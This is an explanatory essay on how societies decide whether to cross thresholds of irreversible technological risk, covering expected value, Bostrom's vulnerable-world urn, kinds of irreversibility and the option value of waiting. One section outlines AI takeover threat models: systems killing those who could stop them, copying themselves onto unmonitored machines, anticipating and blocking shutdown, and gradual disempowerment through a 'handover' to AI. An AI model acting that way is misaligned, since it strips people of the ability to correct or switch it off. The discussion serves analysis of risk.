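# Collective decisions about crossing thresholds of irreversible technological risk

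## The decision and its terms

Some technologies promise large benefits but could cause irreversible harm. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to ask whether testing it might ignite the atmosphere. Similar questions have since come up about the hydrogen bomb, particle colliders, recombinant DNA (genes from one organism spliced into another), edits to human embryos that later generations would inherit, mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses) and advanced artificial intelligence. In each case, people had to decide whether to go ahead, or went ahead without deciding. Decision theory, economics, voting theory and political philosophy all bear on how a society should make such choices, but none of them has a complete answer.

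Seth Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, starts from Russian roulette. Somebody offers you a million dollars to put one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spin it, point it at your head and pull the trigger. Baum, a risk researcher, guesses that most of his readers would refuse. He then imagines a player who is too poor to treat a chronic illness and may not have many years left. The odds are the same, but the game starts to look worth playing because this player has less to lose and more to gain.

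A great downside dilemma is a choice, at the scale of a civilisation, about whether to gamble on a technology. Success would greatly improve the human condition, but failure would be a catastrophe that could end civilisation. Declining the gamble also has a downside, because people would forgo the technology's benefits.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) thinks roulette is the wrong comparison, at least for AI that far exceeds human ability. He prefers the comparison of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. A roulette player can avoid the risk by declining to play, but a patient who declines surgery still faces a small daily risk that adds up until it kills him. The correction is fair, though Baum's sick and penniless player already closely resembles Bostrom's patient, and the two writers differ mainly over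 how desperate they think humanity's present condition is. Neither comparison captures the risk to other people, because the player and the patient risk only their own lives. A technology that could end civilisation endangers everyone, including those who refused to take the risk.

Decision theorists commonly compare gambles by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. An even chance of winning 100 dollars, for example, has an expected value of 50 dollars. Baum applies this method to an imagined artificial general intelligence (a system able to reason across a wide range of subjects, as people can) that would either kill everyone or double the human population with no decline in quality of life. At even odds, the expected population is the same with the machine as without it. If the odds are 51 per cent for doubling and 49 per cent for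 death, the expected population is 7.14 billion (0.51 × 14 billion), compared with the seven billion people of Baum's day. Launching the machine then has the higher expected value, by 140 million people, despite a 49 per cent chance of killing all seven billion.

Baum poses this question without answering it. He also supposes that, without the machine, humanity has a 60 per cent chance of dying out from some other cause, which would make a machine with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone the safer option. Expected value is useful for showing which numbers a decision depends on. It is much less clear whether anyone should follow it when one of the outcomes is human extinction.

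### Thresholds, and four ways of crossing them

A capability threshold is a level of technical ability beyond which new and possibly irreversible consequences can occur. Crossing it means bringing that ability into existence or into use. This changes the range of things that can happen, but harm does not necessarily follow. Several countries have crossed the threshold of nuclear weapons, yet most people alive today have never seen one explode.

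The worst of these is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Beckstead and Ord (2014) use a similar definition in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter written for the British government's chief scientific adviser. Philosophers still argue about the details. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks, among other things, whether the loss should be one of potential or one of expected value. If the survivors of a collapse keep a one-in-a-thousand chance of rebuilding everything, for example, they still have their full potential, but their future has lost nearly all its expected value. A society choosing in advance has reason to avoid both kinds of loss.

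People who argue about "developing" a dangerous technology often treat four acts as one: learning that something is possible, building it, testing it, and deploying it. Any of them can be the point of no return. Beckstead and Ord recount that in 2001 Australian researchers modified mousepox, a disease that mice normally survive, and accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60 per cent, even in mice immune to the original strain. Two years later another team reached 100 per cent, and found therapies that protected the mice. If a laboratory learned how to do the same to a human disease, that discovery could itself be the point of no return.

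- **Learning.** Once the result is out, no one can recall it, and every later group knows that the search will succeed.
- **Building.** A live sample now exists, and a thief or a torn glove can take it out of the building.
- **Testing.** To find out whether the virus spreads, researchers must let it spread between animals, as they did when they passed modified H5N1 influenza through the air from ferret to ferret. A leak at this stage releases something already proven to travel.
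- **Deploying.** Somebody releases the virus on purpose, and it copies itself from there.

"It's only research" is no reassurance until someone has shown which act carries the danger, and that varies from case to case. With the first atomic bomb, the physicists feared the test itself. Stratospheric geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying sunlight-blocking particles into the upper air, looks more like a problem of deployment. Baum notes that the particles drop out within about five or ten years, so the effects of a small trial would end on their own, but a programme that had been masking decades of warming could not safely stop, because temperatures would rise again quickly. There may also be no single dangerous act. Bostrom concedes that superintelligence might arrive through a long series of small advances and deployments, and that he models it as one launch for simplicity.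 If it does arrive gradually, a society that puts off its decision until the launch may find that there is no launch to decide on.

### The urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the best-known picture of how humanity has handled such choices so far, and it is unflattering. It compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that destroys, invariably or by default, the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls, mostly white and none black so far, and cannot put any back.

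Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. Suppose instead that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard would want his colleagues to stop publishing, but few would listen unless he explained why, and explaining would spread the secret. A government that believed him could close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would wonder about the reason, and some would eventually guess it. The government could also try to confiscate the world's glass. In this scenario, the world crosses the threshold when Szilard has the idea, before anyone has built anything.

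From this Bostrom draws a general hypothesis: if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

1. States cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do what more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
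2. The world has no reliable means of solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are involved.
3. Motives vary as widely as they do among actual human beings. Many actors want money, power or status, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom uses "devastation" to mean something short of extinction, such as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

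Bostrom says of the record so far, "We have just been lucky." His reasoning is that we are protected by the difficulty of making nuclear bombs, which comes from properties of uranium and plutonium that nobody chose and nobody knew when the research began. People started to argue about what to do only after the discovery. His verdict seems right about the discovery but somewhat unfair about what followed, since he himself gives treaties and anti-proliferation work part of the credit for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Those choices came late, though, and could help only because the physics made bombs hard to build.

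### Drawn or made?

Unlike balls in an urn, technologies do not start out fully formed. People fund, design, and regulate them, and drop most of them. Long before Bostrom's paper, MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) argued that human choices govern which technologies people develop and adopt. A think-piece for UNESCO, summarised in the University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece*, adds the suspicion that talk of inevitability suits the people who already hold power over those choices.

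The physicist Michael Nielsen has developed the objection most fully, though he is not optimistic about the dangers. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) argues that the number of possible designs grows so fast that humanity will only ever invent a tiny fraction of them, and that ideas and institutions influence which ones it invents. He would therefore ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time, rather than whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering now plausibly puts world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller actors.

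The colour of a ball isn't fixed either. Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems it meets. The order of invention also matters. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) gives the example of a missile shield, which has different implications if it comes before many countries have long-range nuclear missiles than if it comes after.

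Bostrom had conceded much of this in the original paper. He allows that the balls may have textures that hint at their colour, and that elastic bands may join some of them, so that drawing one pulls out others. He also replaces the single hand in the urn with "a throng of scuffling prospectors", all seeking gold, glory and citations.

A narrower but still uncomfortable version of the original picture survives. Institutions direct the search for technologies but have no control over which ones are possible, and Nielsen himself writes of dangerous capabilities "latent in nature". Directed search can even be more dangerous than blind drawing because, as he points out, dangerous weapons usually come from people who understand enough to go looking for them.

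It also matters that somebody else is usually close behind. In *Convergence*, Kelly (2010) reproduces a list of at least six men who each claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. He considers whether the whole sequence of inventions would recur in much the same order if history ran again. This example can't support so broad a claim, because trains and electric motors already existed and the next step was short. It does suggest that when a step is short, one group's refusal to take it rarely does more than delay it. But Bostrom thinks even a month's delay could matter if the dangerous technology imposes a significant risk every month until a defence is ready.

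The objection is also the reason the subject exists. If every draw were blind, a society could choose only whether to stop inventing altogether, which Bostrom considers hopeless. People can decide about a particular threshold only because some dangers give warning and some lines of research are easier to leave alone than others.

### Decisions and mere outcomes

The world may cross a threshold of irreversible risk without anyone choosing the result. Bostrom imagines a private action, open to nearly everyone, that saves each person a small fraction of a year's income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would be enough to tempt that half.

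A handful of well-informed people can also cross a threshold that they wish nobody would cross. In Bostrom's example, the leaders of the American bomb project know of a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would end life on Earth, and settling the matter would take ten more years of study. They would presumably want humanity to wait, but they would also fear that Hitler would not, and so they might go ahead with a test they wished nobody would carry out. Bostrom separates this from a plain misjudgement, in which people could coordinate perfectly well but choose to proceed and turn out to be wrong. That is at least a decision, and better information might have changed it. Rivalry can lead people to cross the threshold even when everyone knows the odds.

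A collective decision requires a group to face the question together, rather than many people each doing what they think best. The procedure must be one that could have gone either way, and a refusal must stop the crossing. By that standard, much of technological history involved no collective decision. Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, remark that once a technology such as geoengineering is available, even a decision to do nothing is a decision. They add that a single nation, or even one wealthy individual, could in principle deploy it. When many parties can each act alone, the most optimistic one tends to decide for the rest.

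A society that wants to do better has to answer three questions. Where is the threshold, and can anyone recognise it before crossing it? Given what is known about the benefits, the danger and the harm from waiting, should anyone cross it? And who may decide for everyone who will live with the result or die from it?

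## What makes a crossing irreversible

Every action is irreversible in the literal sense, because time runs in one direction. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of a man who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and can never get that afternoon back. Marrying, building a road and going on holiday to Greece are irreversible in the same way. A rule against irreversible acts in this sense would forbid every option, including inaction.

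The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm have two more specific ideas in mind. One is the loss of something irreplaceable. If tigers die out, no sum of money makes up for the loss. People do not value a species in the way they value money, so this can be true even if tigers are not infinitely valuable. The other idea, from economics, is sunk costs, meaning money or effort that nobody can recover. An investor can resell a bond, but a company cannot recover what it spends on an advertising campaign, and it can recover only part of what it spends on office computers. By committing itself, the company also gives up the chance to wait for better information, and economists call the value of that chance option value.

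An irreversible change justifies unusual caution only if it is also large and for the worse. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as Sunstein points out, but wisdom teeth need no special protection. People easily confuse whether a change can be undone with whether it is bad, because they often use "irreversible" to condemn a change while seeming only to describe it. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly a value judgement.

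### Cost, duration and scale

For most changes, the useful question is how hard they would be to reverse. People can replant a forest, at some expense, but they cannot revive anyone whom air pollution has killed. Most cases lie between these two, and researchers often don't specify where. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) screened 996 scientific articles for *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* and found 91 that made substantial use of the idea. About three quarters of the 91 never defined it.

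Buhr and colleagues found two meanings of "irreversible" in use. Some authors mean that nothing could ever undo the change, as with extinction. Others mean that nothing will undo it within a period that matters to people, and that period varies widely. Two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a political horizon of less than a century from an ethical horizon of 1,000 or 10,000 years. If an ice sheet took 3,000 years to grow back, its loss would be irreversible on the political horizon but reversible on the 10,000-year one.

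A crossing is irreversible if the affected society could not undo the consequences at any cost it could bear, within a time that matters to it. The definition refers to consequences because removing a technology may not repair the harm it caused. Dismantling every nuclear weapon, for example, would not bring back the people killed at Hiroshima. The definition refers to the affected society because a rich country might be able to clean up poisoned farmland that a poor one would have to abandon.

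The scale of a disaster affects how hard it is to recover, as well as how much is lost. When an earthquake flattens a city, the rest of the country sends money and engineers. If civilisation collapses everywhere at once, there is no unaffected region to send help.

### Four ways to lose the way back

A crossing can destroy something outright, such as a species. It can release something that spreads by itself, so that stopping the release no longer stops the spread. It can produce knowledge that nobody can withdraw. Or it can leave people so dependent on a technology, or so exposed to rivals who have it, that giving it up would harm them more than they could bear.

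One technology can be irreversible in several of these ways. For example, a method for engineering a virus may be published, and the virus may then spread by itself and kill millions of people. It is still useful to separate the mechanisms because their remedies differ. Deaths cannot be undone, but a countermeasure might contain a spreading organism, and people may be able to end their dependence on a technology slowly and at great expense.

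Gene drives are the clearest case of a release that spreads on its own. An animal with one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to about half its offspring. A gene drive is an engineered gene that copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

An ideal gene drive would always copy itself successfully and do its carriers no harm. Only parents with two ordinary copies of the gene could then pass on the ordinary version, so its share of the gene pool would be the square of its share a generation earlier. If the drive started at 1 per cent, the ordinary version would fall from 99 per cent to about 53 per cent in six generations, and to below 1 per cent in nine. Someone who noticed the problem at the halfway point would have three mosquito generations left, or a few weeks to months.

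Real drives do worse than this because copying sometimes fails, carriers may breed less successfully, and mutations can make some animals resistant. Geneticists have also designed drives that fade after a number of generations, and have proposed overwriting a harmful drive with a second one. The second drive would leave its own engineered genes behind, so it would not bring back the original wild population. A drive that sustains itself across a whole species therefore comes close to being categorically irreversible, while one that fades may be reversible, at least if the population survives it. People choose between these designs before releasing any animals.

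Solar geoengineering is almost the opposite case. The particles soon fall out of the air, but Baum noted that a programme that has masked decades of warming cannot safely stop. The danger grows with time because greenhouse gases keep accumulating while the programme runs, and some stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Stopping after one year would expose the world to very little masked warming, whereas stopping after fifty years of rising emissions would leave farmers, cities and wildlife a small fraction of that time to adjust.

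A society could still end such a programme safely by winding it down over several decades while removing carbon dioxide from the air. A short interruption might not matter much if another country could take over before most of the particles had fallen. But a slow exit needs long cooperation, and a great war could end that cooperation and ground the aircraft at the same time. Geoengineering becomes irreversible gradually, as it masks more warming, so a society that wanted to remain able to stop would have to limit how much warming it masked, as well as decide whether to begin.

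### Can anyone uninvent the bomb?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) dispute the claim, often made by opponents of disarmament, that no one can uninvent nuclear weapons. These weapons look like the clearest example of knowledge that nobody can withdraw, but MacKenzie and Spinardi distinguish explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store and copy impersonally, according to their definition as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. Tacit knowledge is what people have not written down and perhaps cannot. They compare it to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima.

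MacKenzie and Spinardi's best evidence comes from states that tried to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Soviet scientists were excellent and Stalin gave their work top priority, but they still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the American project. By 1995 the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced weapons designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if such people died without training successors, a later government would have to reinvent much of what the designers knew.

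The Soviet case is weaker than it first appears, because producing plutonium in a country devastated by war also took a massive effort. Anyone who reinvented the bomb would also know from the start that it works, which the scientists at Los Alamos did not know. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts could put together a crude device reasonably quickly. So uninvention would only be a delay, but it could be very useful if it gave other countries time to notice. American intelligence followed even South Africa's small, secret programme in reasonable detail.

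In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) applies the same reasoning to disarmament, which governments might also want to make hard to reverse. He argues that they would have to dismantle the whole system behind the weapons, including its materials, skills and institutions, and let the tacit knowledge erode.

How far people can withdraw a technology therefore depends on where the ability to use it lies. Making a nuclear bomb takes factories and trained people. A trained AI model is a file, and someone who steals a copy needs computers and some skill to run it, but doesn't need to repeat the work of training it. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument therefore gives much less reason to think that a trained model could be withdrawn.

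### When people could not take control back

One of the main fears about advanced AI is that people will lose the ability to correct, restrain or switch off the systems they have built. That loss might be temporary, for example if engineers lose control of a program and then disconnect the server, but it becomes permanent when the people who want to reverse it no longer can.

All four mechanisms could bring that about. AI systems might kill the people who could stop them, or copy themselves onto machines that nobody monitors. If the methods were public, shutting down one system would not prevent somebody else from building another. A society might also rely on AI so heavily that it could not function without it. Unlike a gene drive or a cloud of particles, a capable AI system might foresee an attempt to stop it and act to prevent the attempt. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, has warned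 that humanity could lose control of unconstrained AI self-improvement, or of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to the news site Common Dreams. People would probably be unable to overcome resistance from a system that capable.

People could also lose control without any resistance. In gradual disempowerment, as researchers call it, AI replaces human labour and decisions until people have little influence left. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates this with an imaginary company that makes hammers. A technology firm starts selling robots that make hammers far faster than people do, and AI agents to run the business side. An owner who refuses to buy them has to compete with companies that use them.

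Suppose the country has second thoughts twenty years later. It could switch the machines off, but the people who knew how to run the factory have retired, and the first firm to go back to human workers would probably lose its customers. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that the loss of tacit knowledge might help the world give up nuclear weapons, but here it would make giving up AI harder.

### The dispute over "handoverism"

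In late 2026, people at the leading AI companies began to argue in public about whether humanity should let this happen. Critics use the word "handoverism" for the view that people should deliberately let AI systems take charge.

Dean Ball's essay *The Silent Consensus*, published in Hyperdimensional and adapted from a Harvard lecture, attacks what he sees as a widespread and mostly unspoken belief that the end of human primacy is inevitable. Ball works at OpenAI but gives the views as his own. He imagines companies whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the factories. Human managers only slow these companies down, so competition pushes the managers aside. In this scenario, people lose control even though each decision to delegate makes sense, no machine rebels, and no owner wants humanity to lose power.

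Ball argues that a citizen does not lose her standing because her neighbour has better judgement, and that she should not lose it because a machine is more intelligent. He does not rely on the claim that AI lacks real understanding, because he expects that claim to fail. He concedes that it is hard to describe how people would stay in charge alongside machines far more intelligent than they are.

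Other critics had Anthropic in mind. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises an Axios report that cited unnamed sources. They said some Anthropic employees associated with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to agree that humans will and should hand over authority to AI safely rather than fight to keep it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called that month for protecting human authority over the future, and Wang had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

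Amodei called the accusation absurd. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his statement, in which he writes that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". He says defenders of autocracy have always promised better or faster decisions, and that even if they were right, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He thinks the same argument applies word for word to government by AI. He distinguishes this from letting AI drive a car or design a cancer drug, about which his view is mixed. He would also consider limits on AI systems that build their successors, and repeats Anthropic's position that it does not expect its model Claude to be able to build its successors safely without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

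The case against Anthropic is thin so far because it rests on unnamed sources and there is a detailed denial. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation, which was not Amodei's own statement.

Defenders of a handover are harder to find in this exchange. The closest is an OpenAI employee, quoted by Mowshowitz, who posts as "roon". He says that opposing a handover in principle is easy, but that embracing the coming machine world has been the best predictor of success for decades, and that organisations end up giving more of themselves to it whatever their original goals. This is more a claim about incentives than a defence of the result. If he is right, though, opposing a handover in principle will do little to prevent one.

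Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear enough for one car or one drug. It helps less with Ball's scenario, in which people never need to vote to transfer the government. They hand over research, investment and manufacturing one task at a time, and later find that the officials they elect control very little. It would be more useful here to ask whether people could take a given task back next year, and whether anyone would still know how to do it.

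The critics of handover have a similar gap. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, observed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants to use AI to monitor other AI so that people stay in control. Mowshowitz replies that this would require capping the pace of progress, and that Barak has no good way to set the cap. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

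### Refusing can be irreversible too

Refusing to cross a threshold can also cause irreversible losses, so the fact that a crossing is irreversible doesn't settle whether to make it. Supporters of advanced AI expect it to cure diseases, and delaying it could mean that some patients die before a cure arrives. Sunstein points out that there are usually irreversible losses on more than one side. A country that cuts its use of fossil fuels cannot recover the money it spends on the change, and it may turn to nuclear power, which carries irreversible dangers of its own. The economist Charles Sims notes that irreversible environmental damage can justify stricter protection, while sunk costs can justify weaker protection and often have the larger effect.

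Refusal can also remove the choice. If a rival crosses the threshold, everyone else has to live with the result. Many people in the United States argue that slowing down would let China develop superintelligence first. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, replies in Common Dreams that the danger threatens China too, and that the Chinese are also concerned about it. Stagnation could remove the choice more slowly. If a field stops work for a generation, its experienced people retire, and a society that changed its mind would have to relearn what they knew.

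A decision can be reversible even if it causes irreversible losses. Deaths during a delay are permanent, but the delay can be ended. A society that refuses to cross this year can cross next year, having lost a year of benefits, whereas one that crosses and suffers an existential catastrophe cannot go back. When only refusal can be revised, that counts in favour of waiting. It doesn't justify waiting regardless of the losses, since a society could postpone the decision every year for a century and lose many lives it might have saved.

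Crossing and refusing are much closer to symmetrical when refusal is permanent as well. Refusal could be permanent if enforcing a ban required a world authority so powerful that nobody could later repeal it. It could also be permanent if another catastrophe would arrive first and only the new technology could prevent it, as in Baum's example of a humanity that already has a 60 per cent chance of dying out. A determined rival has a similar effect, because refusing then gives up the benefits and the influence without removing the danger. People who say that a rival will go ahead anyway therefore need good evidence, because without such a rival they could refuse now and reconsider later.

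Sometimes irreversibility is a reason to act rather than wait. The effects of a small geoengineering trial would fade, but a species driven extinct by warming would not come back.

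## When waiting is worth its cost

A society that crosses a threshold irreversibly gives up the option value of waiting, a loss that cost-benefit analysis can easily miss. An analyst who recommends crossing because its expected value is positive has compared crossing now with never crossing, but not with crossing later, after somebody has checked whether the technology is safe.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that an analysis that ignores future learning will favour irreversible action too early. For example, building on a wild valley destroys it permanently, while preserving it leaves the option to build later. If people expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, they have a reason to wait. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. Pindyck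 (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, applies the same reasoning to companies, whose investments are mostly sunk costs but can often be delayed until more is known about prices and other market conditions.

### A worked example

A hypothetical technology is worth +100 to a society if it is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous, in arbitrary units. It has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, and crossing the threshold to use it is irreversible. The society can cross now or wait one period while researchers test the technology. Waiting delays the benefits, so everything that happens after the delay counts for only 0.9 of its value.

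| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Cross now | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 | 45 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0.9 × 45 | 40.5 |
| Wait for a test that catches 60 per cent of dangerous cases | 0.9 × (95 − 0.4 × 50) | 67.5 |
| Wait for a test that reveals the truth | 0.9 × 95 | 85.5 |

Never crossing is worth zero, so an analysis that ignores future learning favours crossing now. But waiting for either test is much better.

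Even a weak test can justify waiting. Waiting lowers the expected value of crossing from 45 to 40.5, a loss of 4.5. The danger reduces that expected value by 50, or 45 after the discount, so each percentage point of dangerous cases that the test catches adds 0.45. A test that catches 10 per cent of dangerous cases is therefore enough to break even. A perfect test would be worth waiting seven periods for. False alarms make a test less valuable, but the 60 per cent test would still be worth waiting for if it wrongly flagged a quarter of safe technologies as dangerous.

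These results are so lopsided because the possible loss is ten times the possible gain. If the loss were only 200, crossing now would be worth 85, and even a perfect test would barely justify the delay.

In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) summarise the 1974 result for all-or-nothing choices as showing that the decision-maker should delay even when waiting has a cost. That is slightly too strong, because although the prospect of learning favours waiting, the cost of waiting can outweigh it. If the test caught only 5 per cent of dangerous cases, for example, waiting would be worth 42.75 and the society should cross now.

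### Where the knowledge comes from

In the example, researchers can test the technology without crossing the threshold, but sometimes only crossing would reveal the danger. In that case, waiting one period is worth 40.5 and waiting longer is worth less, so the choice is between crossing now and never crossing.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting, which comes as time passes at a fixed scale. Learning by doing risks irreversibly expanding something dangerous, while learning by waiting delays the gains. The two can depend on each other. Some side effects become visible only with time, and new information can change how earlier, reassuring results should be interpreted.

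Koh and Sanguanmoo, writing in June 2026, think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight. They argue that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that continued scaling had taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers. Their point about learning is good, since researchers can't directly study the behaviour of a system that nobody has built. The absence of harm is weaker evidence, because in the worked example a society that crosses at once comes out fine 95 times in 100, even though waiting for a decent test is the better choice.

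Often a society can take a small step instead of crossing or waiting. Suppose a pilot at a tenth of full scale brings a tenth of the benefit or harm and shows after one period whether the technology is safe. The society then expands the technology only if it is safe. This plan is worth 81.45 (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 90), almost as much as waiting for a perfect test.

The pilot is this attractive only because its harm shrinks with its scale. A gene drive that can sustain itself across a whole species could carry nearly the full danger even in a small release. If the pilot in the example carried the full danger, the plan would be worth 36.45, less than crossing at full scale immediately. So a society needs to know whether a trial's possible harm shrinks with its size before approving it because it is small.

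Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a speed limit for technologies that people can scale up in steps. A regulator caps how far a firm may go in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to gamble because it takes a disproportionate share of the gains or doesn't bear all of the harm. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result across everything the firm might know or want. The cap stops a firm that wants to gamble from going further than the regulator would have chosen. If such a firm stays below the cap, it has probably seen a reason to be careful, and its caution also benefits everyone else.

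Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), arrives at a related policy that combines a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experimentation. It compares this policy to regulatory sandboxes, where governments let firms test new financial technology or AI within limits. The proofs don't determine where a government should set the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that to democratic deliberation, along with who should decide and how to enforce the decision.

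### What can go wrong during a delay

In the worked example, the test is also the only thing that happens during the delay. But a rival might cross the threshold in that time without testing, and the society would then share the danger but none of the benefits. If crossing first would prevent this, waiting for the 60 per cent test is the better choice only when the chance of the rival crossing during the delay is below 20 per cent.

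A background danger can justify crossing now at much lower odds. If the new technology would prevent another disaster as bad as the one it might cause, a chance of just over 2 per cent that the other disaster strikes during the delay is enough. People who argue that delay is dangerous may therefore be right even if the danger sounds small, but they have to show that the technology would prevent the disaster in time.

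The speed of development also affects how much a society can learn before it crosses a threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers a self-sustaining acceleration in AI, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Generations of progress might happen in a short period, while regulators, legal systems and democratic procedures lag behind. If a test takes two years and the technology will be ready in six months, the society can use the result only if it can delay crossing the threshold by eighteen months.

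### When better information calls for less caution

Epstein (1980) showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that the more a society expects to learn, the more careful it should be in the meantime if its choice is all-or-nothing, but that this doesn't hold for every choice. In his model, a person makes a decision, receives some information, makes a second decision and then finds out the truth. The information comes with time, whatever the person does.

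If the first decision is simply whether to do something irreversible, a short proof shows that better information can only make holding back more attractive. The information adds nothing to the value of acting, because only a person who has held back can use it.

Things get more complicated when people choose how much to do. Let J(x, b) be the best overall result that a person can expect after first choosing an amount x and then coming to hold beliefs b. Epstein looks at the slope of J, meaning how much J changes when x rises slightly, and asks how that slope varies with the person's beliefs:

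- If the slope is a convex function of beliefs (one that curves upwards), better information calls for a larger x.
- If it is a concave function (one that curves downwards), better information calls for a smaller x.
- If it is neither, the answer depends on the particular risk and the particular information.

Better information spreads the beliefs people might later hold further apart without changing the average belief. This raises the average of a convex function of those beliefs and lowers the average of a concave one.

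Some of Epstein's results are what one would expect. A planner who can pave farmland but never restore it should pave no more than she otherwise would, and usually less, if better information about the value of farms and roads is coming. But someone who expects to learn more about future investment returns might save either more or less. She will be able to use her savings better, which is a reason to save more, but better information also improves her prospects and lets her worry less about the future, which is a reason to save less.

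Which reason is stronger depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly she dislikes gambling with a given share of her wealth. If it is below one, better information makes her save more. If it is above one, she saves less and spends more now, even though she can't get the money back. If it is exactly one, the information doesn't change how much she saves.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found a similar tension in a problem closer to dangerous technology. People consume something useful that may turn out to be toxic. Part of what they consume in the first period can still harm them in the second, and scientists learn more about the danger in between. Better science will let people adjust to the danger, so they will be better off later and have less reason to hold back now. But it will also make their future exposure vary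 more with what scientists find, which leads people who prepare for uncertain futures to hold back more.

The balance depends on the function v that describes how much people value different levels of consumption. Absolute risk aversion is A = −v″/v′. Prudence, which measures how strongly people save in response to future risk, is P = −v‴/v″. Better science calls for lower consumption now only if P is at least 2A. If relative risk aversion is constant, this condition requires it to be no more than one. Estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100, according to Gollier and colleagues, so the condition may not hold. The condition is sufficient only in certain cases, such as when the risk is small or has just two possible outcomes.

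Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution when that condition holds. In one simulation by Gollier and colleagues with relative risk aversion of 0.5, moving from no information to the most informative case cuts first-period consumption from 10 to 4. If people also can't remove the toxic material faster than it decays, consumption falls below 2. When relative risk aversion is 2, the effects of information and irreversibility conflict, and better information can raise or lower consumption.

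Precautions can be irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues cite the economist Charles Kolstad, who observed that if a country invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low, it can't instantly get rid of the equipment. In his model, this makes a precautionary policy the wrong choice.

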